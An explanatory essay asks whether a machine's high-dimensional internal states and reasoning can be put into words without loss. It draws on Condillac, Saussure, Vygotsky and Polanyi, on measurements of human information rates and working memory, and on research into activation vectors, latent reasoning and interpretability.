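# Whether High-Dimensional Machine Reasoning Can Be Put into Human Language Without Losing Content

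## What is the argument that words are too narrow?

A neural network is a computer program that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. The training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program's answers are right. Neural networks now identify subatomic particles, assess loan applications and play chess better than any person. Their builders often cannot say why a network gave a particular answer, so people who want the reasons, usually in words, have to extract them afterwards.

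Some writers hold that for certain results nobody will ever manage this. Their argument takes an old complaint about human speech, that a thought is wider than a sentence, and applies it to machines. Laid out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Some true results depend on many variables that act together.
2. A machine can represent all of those variables at once.
3. Speech and text deliver their items one at a time.
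4. A listener can hold and combine only a few items at once.
5. So nobody can convey such a result to a person whole.

Each premise is plausible on its own. The conclusion is harder to judge because it doesn't specify what "whole" means or which premise it depends on most.

### Three switches and a lamp

A stairwell lamp has three switches, and flipping any one of them always switches the lamp between on and off. When all three switches are down, the lamp is off. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Each switch has two positions, so the three switches have eight possible states, and three bits specify which state they are in.

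A program could store one of those states as a list of numbers, say (1, 0, 1) for up, down, up. Each place in the list is a dimension, so this list has three. Language models, the programs that read and write text, also hold their internal state as a list of numbers, called an activation vector. It is often thousands of numbers long, and the numbers are not limited to 0 and 1. The model outputs a sequence of tokens, one per step, each a word or a piece of a word.

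The effect of the first switch depends on the other two. When it is up, the lamp is on if the other two agree and off if they differ. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable changes with the values of others. Averaged over all positions of the other two, each switch here has no effect, so a description that took the switches one at a time would miss everything. But interaction alone does not make a result impossible to put into words, since one short sentence describes this case completely: the lamp is on when an odd number of switches is up.

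"Up, down, up" is a lossless translation of (1, 0, 1) because a reader can recover the list exactly. "Two switches are up" is lossy because three different states fit it. A reader of the lossy version can still tell that the lamp is off, but can't use it to set the switches back as they were.

The lamp is easy to describe because the electrician followed a pattern. Suppose someone had instead tossed a coin for each combination of switch settings to decide whether the lamp should be on. Coin tosses seldom produce a pattern that a sentence could describe, so a full account would usually need a table with one entry per combination, or eight entries for three switches and 1,048,576 for twenty.

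### Speed, length and the listener

Reading the table aloud at one entry per second would take about twelve days for twenty switches and 34 years for thirty. The argument tends to mix three separate complaints about this.

The claim that words are too narrow can refer to three different limits. The first is bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per unit of time. A slow channel delays a message without losing any of it, and a faster channel solves the problem. The second is the length of the message. A table with one entry for each combination of thirty on-off switches has more than a billion entries, however fast it is sent. The third is the capacity of the listener, who may receive every entry and be unable to put them together. Even a short message can be hard to follow. "The first switch works unless the second is up, except when the third is down, and then the fourth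 reverses it" takes a few seconds to say, but most people would need to write it down to work it out.

Premise 3 is about speed and premise 4 is about the listener, but no premise is about length. This gap is a problem because extra time and written notes partly address the first two limits but don't help with a message that has no short form. The claims about speed, the listener and length also need different evidence. Researchers cannot show that a result lacks a short description by measuring how fast people talk, or learn about human memory by proving that some object lacks one.

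### Four things that might get across

"Content", like "whole", is a loose word. It could mean at least four things that might pass from a machine to a person: the statement (the claim itself), the warrant (the reason to believe it), the procedure (the method that produces the result) and the understanding (the grasp needed to use and extend the result).

Chess shows the difference between a statement and its warrant. A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a hypothetical engine that gives up its queen and justifies the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. The statement that the queen move wins fits in a few characters of chess notation. The warrant is the forced mate itself. If the opponent has only one legal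 reply at each of eleven turns, a club player can go through the single line of play in minutes. With three legal replies at each turn, there are up to 177,147 lines, and it would be sensible to have a second program check them.

The procedure is the engine's code and any numbers its scoring uses. People can copy it without loss but can't carry it out by hand during a game. Understanding would let a player recognise the next position in which such a sacrifice works. A player might have the move, the mating lines and the code and still lack that understanding. Conversely, a coach's remark that the enemy king has lost its defenders gives some understanding but doesn't prove that this particular move works.

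Often a chess engine finds no forced win and, after examining millions of positions, rates a quiet move slightly above the alternatives. The claim that this move is best is as easy to state as it would be with a forced win, but the reason to believe it is now mostly the engine's record of winning games.

### The line of speech

The observation behind premise 3 is much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac* retells how the eighteenth-century French philosopher imagined language beginning between two people. One of them sees a dangerous animal and takes fright. The idea of the animal, the judgment about it and the fear arise at about the same time, as do the pointing arm, the cry and the look on the face. The other person can understand this only by attending first to what the finger points at and then to the face, and so takes in one after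 another the ideas that the first person had all at once.

Condillac did not count this as a loss, because he thought a speaker who wants to be understood begins to break her own ideas into parts, which makes further ideas available to her. His *Logic* has a companion example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Guests arrive at a château by night, and at dawn someone briefly opens the windows on a vast view of fields, towns and mountains. The guests have all seen the whole view, but none of them can say what they saw. If the windows stay open, they have no new sensations, but they have time to attend to the parts in turn and notice how they are related. Condillac's posthumous *La Langue des calculs* (1798) opens by declaring that every language is an analytic method. If he was right, putting a view into words one piece at a time is part of coming to know it.

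The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure turned the observation into a principle in *Course in General Linguistics* (1916). He argued that the signifier, his name for the sound side of a word as opposed to the concept it stands for, unfolds only in time and is therefore a line, measurable in a single dimension. Visual signals such as those used at sea can group several elements at once, while spoken ones form a chain, and writing replaces succession in time with a line of marks. He thought linguists had neglected to state the principle because it was so obvious, and he called its consequences "incalculable". But the principle is about signifiers and does not show that concepts are linear too. For example, "the lamp is on when an odd number of switches is up" is a chain of words about a relation that has no first or last member.

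The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky states the claim about thought itself most clearly in *Thinking and Speech* (1934). His example is the sight of a barefoot boy in a blue shirt running down the street. He sees the boy, the shirt, its colour, the running and the missing shoes together, but has to separate them in speech. He compares thought to a hovering cloud "which gushes a shower of words".

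People cite Vygotsky's comparison of thought to a cloud in support of the argument, but his own position gives it less support. He rejected the view, which he attributed to Henri Bergson and the Würzburg school of psychologists, that thought is already complete without words and that words distort it. He held that thought is completed in the word. He discusses a character in a story by Uspenskii who is tormented by an idea he cannot express, and concludes that the man's thinking had not succeeded as a process. The man knew what he wanted to think only in the way that someone who fails to remember a thing knows it. So the feeling of having a thought too rich for language is weak evidence that such a thought exists.

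Most later writers repeat a phrase from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher: "we can know more than we can tell". *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces it to his book *The Tacit Dimension*. His reasoning appears in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which begins with cyclists and swimmers, who keep their balance or stay afloat but cannot tell how. He says that in any skill, people attend to the whole performance and rely on the particulars without attending to them. If they focus on the particulars, the performance breaks down. Recognising a face works the same way. British police at the time used a file of 550 facial features to build a likeness from a witness's memory, but the composite still served only as one clue among others.

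Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but not fully put into words. Polanyi grants that some of it can become explicit. In one experiment he cites, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock but named the wrong syllables when asked. Once someone had identified the right syllables, they were easy to observe. Polanyi also grants that people teach skills successfully, but he argues that instructions leave a gap, which the pupil bridges by discovering something the teacher could not say. In the argument about machines, his account supports the idea that a text never contains the understanding, but it also describes how understanding regularly passes from one person to another anyway.

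### Two recent statements

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broadest version of the argument. His first claim, unexplainability, is that some decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. His second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

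His main example is a network that approves or refuses a loan after looking at a hundred facts about the applicant. A report listing every fact and its weight would be accurate but of little use. If the report gave only the one or two most important facts, it would be easy to read but inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. He argues that this difficulty is one of principle by comparing explanation to lossless compression. A decision together with the model behind it can be coded as a whole number, and there are fewer short codes than long ones, so no method can shorten every number without loss. Some decisions therefore have no explanation shorter than the full model.

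The counting argument is sound, but it shows only that some numbers cannot be shortened, not that the numbers encoding real loan decisions are among them. It also doesn't depend on human limits, as Yampolskiy in effect concedes when he says the problem remains if another AI is asking. His second claim does depend on them. He cites a short-term memory of about seven items and a gap in intelligence between AI and people that he thinks is wider than the one between a scientist and a small child.

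He also changes what he requires of an explanation. In the loan case, it must preserve everything relevant in the model's computation, while in the chess case, the ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. Such a proof can leave out the computation entirely. The mating line proves the queen sacrifice correct but doesn't show how the engine found it. The same example counts against his closing generalisation that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, because a mate in twelve with forced replies is both.

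Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, uses the example of identifying top quarks, which are unstable particles, from the debris of their decay (*Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, 2022). Physicists traditionally look for features they understand, such as signs in the debris of another particle, the W boson. A network trained on simulated data, with no physics built in, does significantly better. Researchers can then extract a few simple measurable quantities from the network, hoping that the right combination will do as well. According to Schwartz, the network always outperforms them, and that margin is what makes it valuable. People can only reduce the machine's understanding to their own language, he writes, since "we cannot process its language directly".

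Schwartz expects the gap between machine and human understanding to widen as networks grow, and he thinks people should accept it. He argues that symmetry and good notation matter so much in physics partly because human minds need ideas in manageable blocks, and that a machine may have more powerful concepts that no person will ever understand. Mario Krenn and colleagues argue in the same journal issue that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a human. Schwartz disagrees, comparing this to expecting to teach calculus to a cat.

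The quark case is better evidence than the cat case. It shows that the simple quantities people have drawn from the network so far perform worse than the full network, though this doesn't rule out finding a better set later. Physicists can state how the network classifies a given particle, and they can test its reliability on simulated events where they know the right answer. But they don't have a procedure of their own that works as well, and they don't understand why the network's works.

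### The main replies

The replies go to different steps of the argument:

- Results that involve many variables often follow a pattern that a short description captures.
- A string of symbols can encode an object with any number of dimensions, as a picture file does, so serial delivery costs time and not content.
- People get round the limit on how many items they can combine by folding several into one new concept or symbol.
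- Charts and moving images can show many relations side by side.
- An explanation that loses detail may keep everything that matters for the purpose at hand.
- A person can have good grounds to believe a result, for instance from a proof that a computer has checked, without following the reasons for it.

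## How much information do speech, text and a model's internal states carry?

Speech delivers words one at a time, and the more predictable a word is, the less information it carries. After "salt and", most English speakers expect "pepper", so hearing it tells them almost nothing. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, defined the information in an event with probability p as −log₂ p bits. A word with a one-in-sixteen chance carries four bits, and a word that is certain carries none. The entropy of a source is the average information per event.

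### Thirty-nine bits per second or ten

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) report the most extensive measurement of speech in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 people reading up to 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages, with the same content in every language. After cutting pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, they counted syllables per second. They then used large collections of written text to compute how uncertain a syllable is given the one before it. Multiplying the two gives an information rate in bits per second.

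Languages differ a good deal in how much information a syllable carries and how fast people speak. A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits and a Vietnamese one 8.0, while individual readers averaged from 4.3 to 9.1 syllables per second. But people tend to speak faster in languages with less informative syllables, so the differences partly cancel. The mean information rate was 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

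The biologists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrive at a figure about four times lower for human behaviour in general. Their standard case is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit, an estimate that goes back to Shannon, so the typist works at ten bits per second. They ignore how hard the typist strikes each key because it makes no difference to the text. They apply the same reasoning to activities that have little in common with typing:

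| Activity | Where the number comes from | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 300 seconds | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words per minute, 5 characters per word | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
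| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second at 1 bit each | 28–45 |

"Ten bits per second" is a round number. Some of these rates are half that and some are four times as high. The cube and card figures come from record holders.

Their survey gives two rates for speech, 13 bits per second for the listener and Coupé's 39 for the speaker. Most of the gap comes from how much context each calculation uses. Coupé and colleagues had only word frequencies for several of their languages, so their calculation ignores the preceding words and treats "pepper" as no more predictable after "salt and" than anywhere else. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) had a language model estimate the probability of each word in recorded English conversations from the preceding 128 tokens, or over half a minute of talk. The average word then carried 4 bits, as much as a choice among sixteen equally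 likely words, and the rate came to 13 bits per second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.

The comparison is imperfect because Coupé's speakers read prepared texts, while Bergey and DeDeo's were chatting. The lower figure also depends on the language model used. People who predict each other better than the model does are exchanging even less information, while an inattentive listener finds the conversation less predictable than the model does.

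Listeners can't predict much of what they hear about an unfamiliar result, so each word should carry more information. But people produce less predictable words more slowly. Expert typists lose most of their speed when copying random characters, and Bergey and DeDeo found that people take longer over the same word when the context makes it less expected.

### Are words the narrow part?

People take in the cube and the cards about as slowly as they take in speech, even though neither involves sentences. This counts against the argument that words are too narrow, because if language were the bottleneck, people should take in information much faster when it doesn't come in words. Zheng and Meister apply this to Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, which builds brain implants partly to get round the slowness of fingers and speech. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through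 the implant at about ten bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

The six million cone cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times more than the person acts on. Nearly all of this information is lost between the eye and the decision. Zheng and Meister say that nobody knows why the later stages of processing handle only one thing at a time.

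Zheng and Meister also suggest why a thought seems to contain much more than a sentence, as in Vygotsky's image of the cloud. Ten bits distinguish 1,024 options, so a person could turn to any one of about a thousand thoughts or actions in the next second. According to Zheng and Meister, this makes all of them feel present at once, although they can only happen one after another. This is a conjecture, and they don't report an experiment that tests it.

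*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the ten-bit rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second, so it applies only to tasks with a defined set of outcomes. Zheng and Meister accept that a rate would be hard to define for dancing or dreaming. Following a proof is probably closer to dancing than to typing in this respect. A reader may spend a week on a line that takes three seconds to read aloud, and the delay has little to do with how fast the symbols arrived.

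### One token and one vector

For machines, the comparison usually starts with the number of bits in a token and in an activation vector. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens chooses one at each step. If all were equally likely, the choice would carry log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, or about 17 yes-or-no questions' worth. An activation vector of 10,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 160,000 bits, about 9,600 times as many. By this count, a model that turns its vector into a single token keeps about one ten-thousandth of the bits.

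But 17 bits and 160,000 bits are both upper limits. For the token, it's fairly easy to estimate how far real text falls below the limit. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used a model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and tokens in their sample of web text averaged 4.79 characters. At Shannon's one bit per character, that makes about 5 bits per token instead of 17. They also found that text becomes steadily more predictable as the model is given more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. A token late in a long document therefore carries less information than the same token would near the start.

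The gap between capacity and content is much larger for the vector. Its 160,000 bits count every setting that its numbers could take. Counted the same way, a typist hitting ten keys per second on a 64-key keyboard would produce 6 bits per keystroke, or 60 bits per second, because the count would include every possible string of gibberish. Many of the vector's settings may also differ only in ways that never affect what the model does next, just as the force of a keystroke doesn't affect which letter appears. Setting a person's ten bits per second beside a vector's 160,000 bits compares measured content with nominal capacity. The equivalent human figure would be the roughly one billion bits per second that enter through the eye.

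A language model is a fixed calculation, so its weights and the text it has read determine its activation vectors. This sets a tighter limit on how much information the vectors can carry. Suppose a model processes text in 100 successive layers, with one vector of 10,000 numbers per layer for each token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then produces 100,000 vectors, or nominally 16 billion bits, which would take about fifty years to dictate at ten bits per second. But the prompt contains at most 16,600 bits, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it on the same prompt and recover every vector (assuming the same arithmetic, down to the rounding). For someone who has the weights, the vectors add no information to the prompt. If the model picks some of its own tokens at random, the record has to include those tokens, but they are text as well.

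"Run this model on this prompt" is therefore a lossless description of an internal state. It's short only because it assumes the reader has a copy of the model, including its weights, which are billions of numbers that may encode a great deal. The instruction tells the reader how to reproduce the state but doesn't help them understand it.

### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of a vector's capacity a model can use. They froze a language model's weights. For each text, they placed one extra vector in front of it and adjusted the vector's numbers until the model could predict the text token by token. They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct earlier tokens at each step.

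Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, recovered passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. The passages came from old books that the model might have seen in training, but the limit was the same for amateur fiction published after the model's release. For random strings of dictionary words, it fell to 792 tokens. The vector removed a similar amount of the model's uncertainty for all three kinds of text: about 4,900 bits for the books, 4,800 for the fiction and 4,500 for the random words. The limit was therefore on how unpredictable the whole text was to the model, and length mattered only because it added to that total.

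The smaller Llama-3.2-1B used far less than its vector's nominal capacity. The vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, and the measured gain was about 2,100 bits, or about 6% of that. The unused part varies by model, since some models of similar size did worse and the larger Llama did better.

This experiment shows that one vector can steer a model through several pages of text, so a model that writes a single token may well leave out a lot. But all of the recovered content came out as a sequence of tokens, which is a counterexample to the claim that a list of thousands of numbers can't be put into words without loss. It is an easy counterexample, because the content was text to begin with. The vectors also had to be found through a long search. A model doesn't normally store a short story in one vector as it reads, and this experiment doesn't measure how much it does store.

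Faster methods of turning text into vectors compress it much less. Kuratov and colleagues report that the lossless ones typically shorten a text by a factor of ten at most. In one earlier design that they describe, a modified copy of a language model turns a passage into vectors, and the original model reads the vectors in place of the passage. This effectively shortens the passage by a factor of four. Another method reaches a factor of up to 480, but with a substantial loss of quality. These methods work because engineers train one network to produce vectors that the other can use, and there's no similar way to put a vector into a person.

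### What a model gains by skipping words

A language model that reasons in text writes its intermediate steps one token at a time. For each token, it computes a vector, uses it to pick the token and feeds that token in as its next input. In latent reasoning, the model carries out the intermediate steps in activation vectors, without picking tokens or writing text.

The best-known version is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). It feeds the vector that would have produced a token back into the model as the next input. Its main test, ProsQA, consists of logic questions that require finding a chain of up to six links through a web of relations with many wrong paths. Training begins with written steps and replaces them with vectors one at a time, until six vectors stand in for the whole written argument.

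*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) repeats this training on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. The model answered 85.3% of 300 held-out questions correctly when it reasoned in writing and 99% when it reasoned in vectors. These figures come from the best point in a single training run for each method, on a puzzle the model was specifically trained to solve, so they don't show that a large general model would gain as much.

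Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, explain where such a gain could come from, using a cleaner puzzle called graph reachability. Suppose trains run one way from station A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E and F, and from F to G. There is also a station H. Which station can a passenger starting at A reach, G or H, given that exactly one is reachable?

A model that writes its steps has to name one station at a time. It might go from A to B to D, then have to go back because no train leaves D. In the construction of Zhu and colleagues, the vector can contain several stations at once. The many dimensions give each station its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so the network can add several stations together and still tell which ones are in the sum. The vector starts with A alone. After one step it is a blend of A, B and C, after two it also contains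 D, E and F, and after three it also contains G. A final comparison shows that the blend contains G but not H.

They prove that a two-layer network can solve any such puzzle in D continuous steps, where D is the diameter of the graph, the largest number of trains needed to travel between any two stations. The best known method for a fixed-depth network with written steps needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of stations. For 100 stations and a diameter of 10, that means 10 continuous steps compared with on the order of 10,000 written ones. In their experiments, a two-layer network with continuous steps also did better than a twelve-layer network with written steps. The blending developed on its own during training, even though the examples showed only the best route.

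This is probably the strongest evidence that a machine gains something, namely speed, by not using words. Zhu and colleagues compare their method with the best known written one, and they say it's unclear whether fewer written steps would do. The content of the blended vector is easy to express. After three steps it amounts to a list, "A, B, C, D, E, F, G", which fully describes where the search has got to. The answer can be justified even more briefly, since anyone can check the route A, C, F, G against the timetable without knowing that the machine followed all the other lines at the same time. Justifying the claim that no train reaches H would take longer, because it would require the full list of reachable stations and a check that no train runs from a station on the list to one that isn't. That justification could still be written as text, though on a large network it could take many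 pages.

Writing out its reasoning can sometimes help a language model. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have limited bandwidth in the mechanism that passes information between positions in a text. Some problems, such as graph reachability, need more bandwidth than their mathematical model of this limit allows. GPT-4o and the versions of Claude and Gemini that they tested failed on fairly small examples of such problems. Schnabel and colleagues also prove that breaking a problem into written steps can always bring it within the limit. Information is therefore restricted inside the model as well as at its output, and writing a step down and reading it back can help a model somewhat as a sheet of paper helps a person.

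### From serial to lossy

Conveying content one word at a time doesn't in itself lose any of it. A digital state is a finite list of numbers, each with a finite number of digits, so anyone can write it out in full. A 16-bit number takes four characters in hexadecimal notation, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. A vector of 10,000 such numbers takes 40,000 characters, or about twenty pages of print. Someone who types those pages into another computer without error has the same vector, with every relation among its numbers intact.

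Even if some states, perhaps those in a brain, aren't digital and have values that no finite string captures exactly, noise makes the later digits of those values meaningless. The voltage of a cone cell in the eye varies continuously, but Zheng and Meister estimate that it transmits only about 270 bits per second, because random fluctuations swamp finer differences. A finite string can therefore carry everything in the signal that depends on the light.

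A model that picks one token leaves out most of what its vector contains because it stops after that token. Given enough tokens and a way of reading the vector out, it could express the rest. Expressing content one token at a time takes longer, but does not in itself lose any of it.

The reply addresses premise 3 but not the other objections. Time can still be a serious problem, since a message that takes fifty years to dictate is no use to anyone. Whether a shorter message exists depends on the content's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces that content.

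A reader would also need the right model to recover the story from the twenty pages of digits, because Kuratov and colleagues fitted each vector to one particular frozen model. The digits are lossless because they copy every number without interpreting any of them, so they don't show which numbers matter. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activation vectors into sentences and back again, are one attempt to give people a readable version.

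The listener is also still limited. A stenographer could transcribe all 40,000 characters correctly without understanding what the model had worked out.

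## How many interacting variables can a person follow?

A café in the city sells 90 iced coffees and 30 hot ones on a summer day, and 50 iced and 40 hot on a winter day. Iced coffee leads by 60 cups in summer and by 10 in winter. The season changes how much the type of drink matters, so the two variables interact. Adding more variables, each with two values, produces sentences like these:

- **Two-way:** Iced coffee's lead over hot coffee is larger in summer than in winter.
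- **Three-way:** Summer adds more to iced coffee's lead over hot coffee in the city than in the village.
- **Four-way:** The extra that the city adds to summer's effect on iced coffee's lead over hot coffee is larger at weekends than on weekdays.
- **Five-way:** The weekend's boost to the extra that the city adds to summer's effect on iced coffee's lead over hot coffee is larger for students than for pensioners.

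Most people can't keep in mind what a five-way interaction means, even though it is easy to state and calculate. The five-way sentence has 27 ordinary words and takes about ten seconds to say, so bandwidth is not the problem. The two-way interaction is a difference between two differences (60 − 10 = 50 cups), and each further variable doubles the number of sales figures involved, to 8, 16 and then 32. Anyone with a pencil can work out the five-way interaction in 31 subtractions.

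### Thirty academics and their bar graphs

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can follow before they lose track. Each problem consisted of bar graphs of made-up results and an incomplete sentence, which participants had to complete to match the graphs. One set of problems was about whether people's preference for fresh over frozen cakes differs between chocolate and carrot cakes. The interactions involved two to five variables. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading this kind of data.

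Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, the participants did no better than guessing. They also became less confident as the problems grew. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news account of the study, quotes one participant as saying "I kept losing information".

Halford and colleagues chose interactions because unfamiliar ones are hard to break into parts, which is how people normally avoid this kind of overload. A baker, for example, treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step, without thinking about each ingredient separately. In an unfamiliar interaction, any partial answer holds only for particular values of the other variables. Knowing how much summer helps iced coffee in the city at weekends doesn't settle how much it helps in the village on a Tuesday. The order of the interaction therefore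 determines how many variables a person has to relate at once. To check that they were not just measuring the effect of a more crowded page, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars and a similar amount of text.

This study is small and its task is unusual, and some of the difficulty may come from the nested wording rather than the relation it describes. Halford concludes much more broadly in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that people would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world. But mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with five or more dimensions, using notation so they don't have to picture every dimension at once. The experiment is better evidence about how much a person can relate at once than about what a person can eventually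 understand.

### Four of what?

The experiment is based on relational complexity theory, which measures how hard a piece of reasoning is by the number of things a person must relate in a single decision. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, a person has to relate all three people to conclude that Ann is taller than Carl. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

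Research on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, has produced a similar number. The psychologist George Miller suggested about seven items in 1956, the figure that Yampolskiy cites. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) says that Miller meant it as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan puts the real limit at three to five chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one.

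In a common test, people see some coloured squares for a fraction of a second and then judge whether one of them has changed colour. Suppose a person remembers k of the N squares and guesses about the rest. If h is the share of changes they notice and c is the share of unchanged squares they correctly call unchanged, guessing cancels out and k = N(h + c − 1). Someone who scores 75% on both measures with eight squares remembers 8 × 0.5 = 4 of them.

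Other tests give estimates of six or seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to find out why. When people could look at the squares for five seconds, the estimate rose, probably because they had time to group them. In another test, people learned to press a different key for each feature of a figure, such as its colour or shape. The estimate from this test was about one higher than from the squares test with brief viewing. Morra and colleagues suggest that people doing the squares test use one unit of capacity on the procedure, which the usual count leaves out. If so, counting that unit would close part of the gap between four and seven.

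To follow interactions, a person needs to remember the links between items more than the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but the wrong word nearly always came from the same list. They still remembered the words but had lost track of where each one belonged. Oberauer concludes that the limit on working memory applies to temporary links, which he calls bindings.

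Chen, Zhou and Shen (2019), in *The Storage of Dynamic Relations in Visual Working Memory*, tested memory for relations directly with pairs of moving objects that constrained each other, like two balls joined by a spring. People could hold about two such relations, and did worse when one object was related to several others. Two separate pairs contain four objects, which fits Halford's limit, though this may be a coincidence.

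*Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* objects that people must often also keep other facts in mind for later use, which adds to the load even if those facts are not part of the relation. Someone reading a real explanation may therefore be able to follow fewer than four variables. The exact number matters little for the argument about machines, since even the highest estimates that Morra and colleagues review are about eight, and an activation vector has thousands of numbers.

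### Chunks, steps and paper

People understand a lot of science that involves more variables than they can relate at once. Experts get further by chunking, which means treating several items as one. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, cite a classic finding that expert chess players can rebuild a position after a brief look because they see groups of pieces where a novice sees separate ones.

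Chunking hides the relations between the variables it combines. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates this with speed. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation between three quantities, but a speedometer shows it as one. A driver who thinks only of the needle's position can't work out how the speed would change if the same trip took twice as long. The chunk is enough when only the current speed matters.

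A chunk therefore helps if it has far fewer values than the items it replaces. Suppose the stairwell lamp has twenty switches and is on when an odd number of them is up. A person can reduce the first ten switches to "odd" or "even", so two values replace 1,024 settings. Even a child could follow this twenty-way interaction. If a coin toss instead decided whether the lamp was on for each setting of all twenty switches, almost certainly no two settings of the first ten would combine with the other ten in the same way, so a chunk would still need all 1,024 values.

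The second way around the limit is to work in steps that each pass only a little information to the next. A person walking along the row of switches has to remember only whether the count so far is odd or even. Steps help less with the café's 31 subtractions. They give the person the right number and a reliable way of getting it, but the five-way sentence is still as hard to grasp as before. Working in steps can therefore convey the procedure, and often the warrant, without conveying the understanding.

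People can also write things down. *Regulating Memory Use* points out that people must remember a set amount in laboratory tests but decide for themselves how much to remember in most everyday activities. A cook looks back at the recipe, and a loan officer could use a spreadsheet to look up any of the hundred facts in Yampolskiy's example. Diagrams can also reduce how much people have to hold in mind, although Halford's participants already had graphs in front of them.

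Paper and software help less when there are too many relations to look up. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 sets of four. In a real loan model, most of these probably contribute little. But if every set of four interacted in its own way, and the officer spent ten seconds reading a sentence about each, reading them all would take more than a year without a break. Halford's participants could just about understand each sentence. A program could show any of them on request, but the officer would have to know which to ask for.

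Time pressure makes this harder. Halford says in the University of Queensland piece that an overloaded worker may be unable to proceed. He considers it more serious if the worker falls back on a simplified version of the task and makes the wrong decision, which could easily happen without the worker noticing.

### What longer explanations do to readers

In experiments, people have had trouble with large explanations even when the variables in them didn't interact. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and people saw either its formula or only its output. The formula added up a separate amount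 for each fact it used, such as $350,000 per bathroom.

People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. The researchers had predicted the first result but found the second only when they went back over the data from their first two experiments.

The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A third bathroom is worth less when there is only one bedroom, but the formula had no term for this interaction, so its price estimate was much too high. People who saw the formula corrected the mistake less than people who didn't. In a later experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. It seems that people could reason about the bathrooms, but the display of numbers had kept them from noticing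 that the combination was unusual.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues varied both the length and the structure of explanations. Participants used written rules to decide which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The team recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stall on any question. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six.

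Surprisingly, defining a recurring condition once and then using its name made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than spelling the condition out each time. This is evidence against chunking as a quick way to help people follow more variables. Unlike a chess player, who knows the chunks from long practice, a reader has to keep looking up a new definition. But the number of new concepts had no clear effect on accuracy. These readers could handle up to five if they took longer, although the practice test had already screened out many people who would have struggled.

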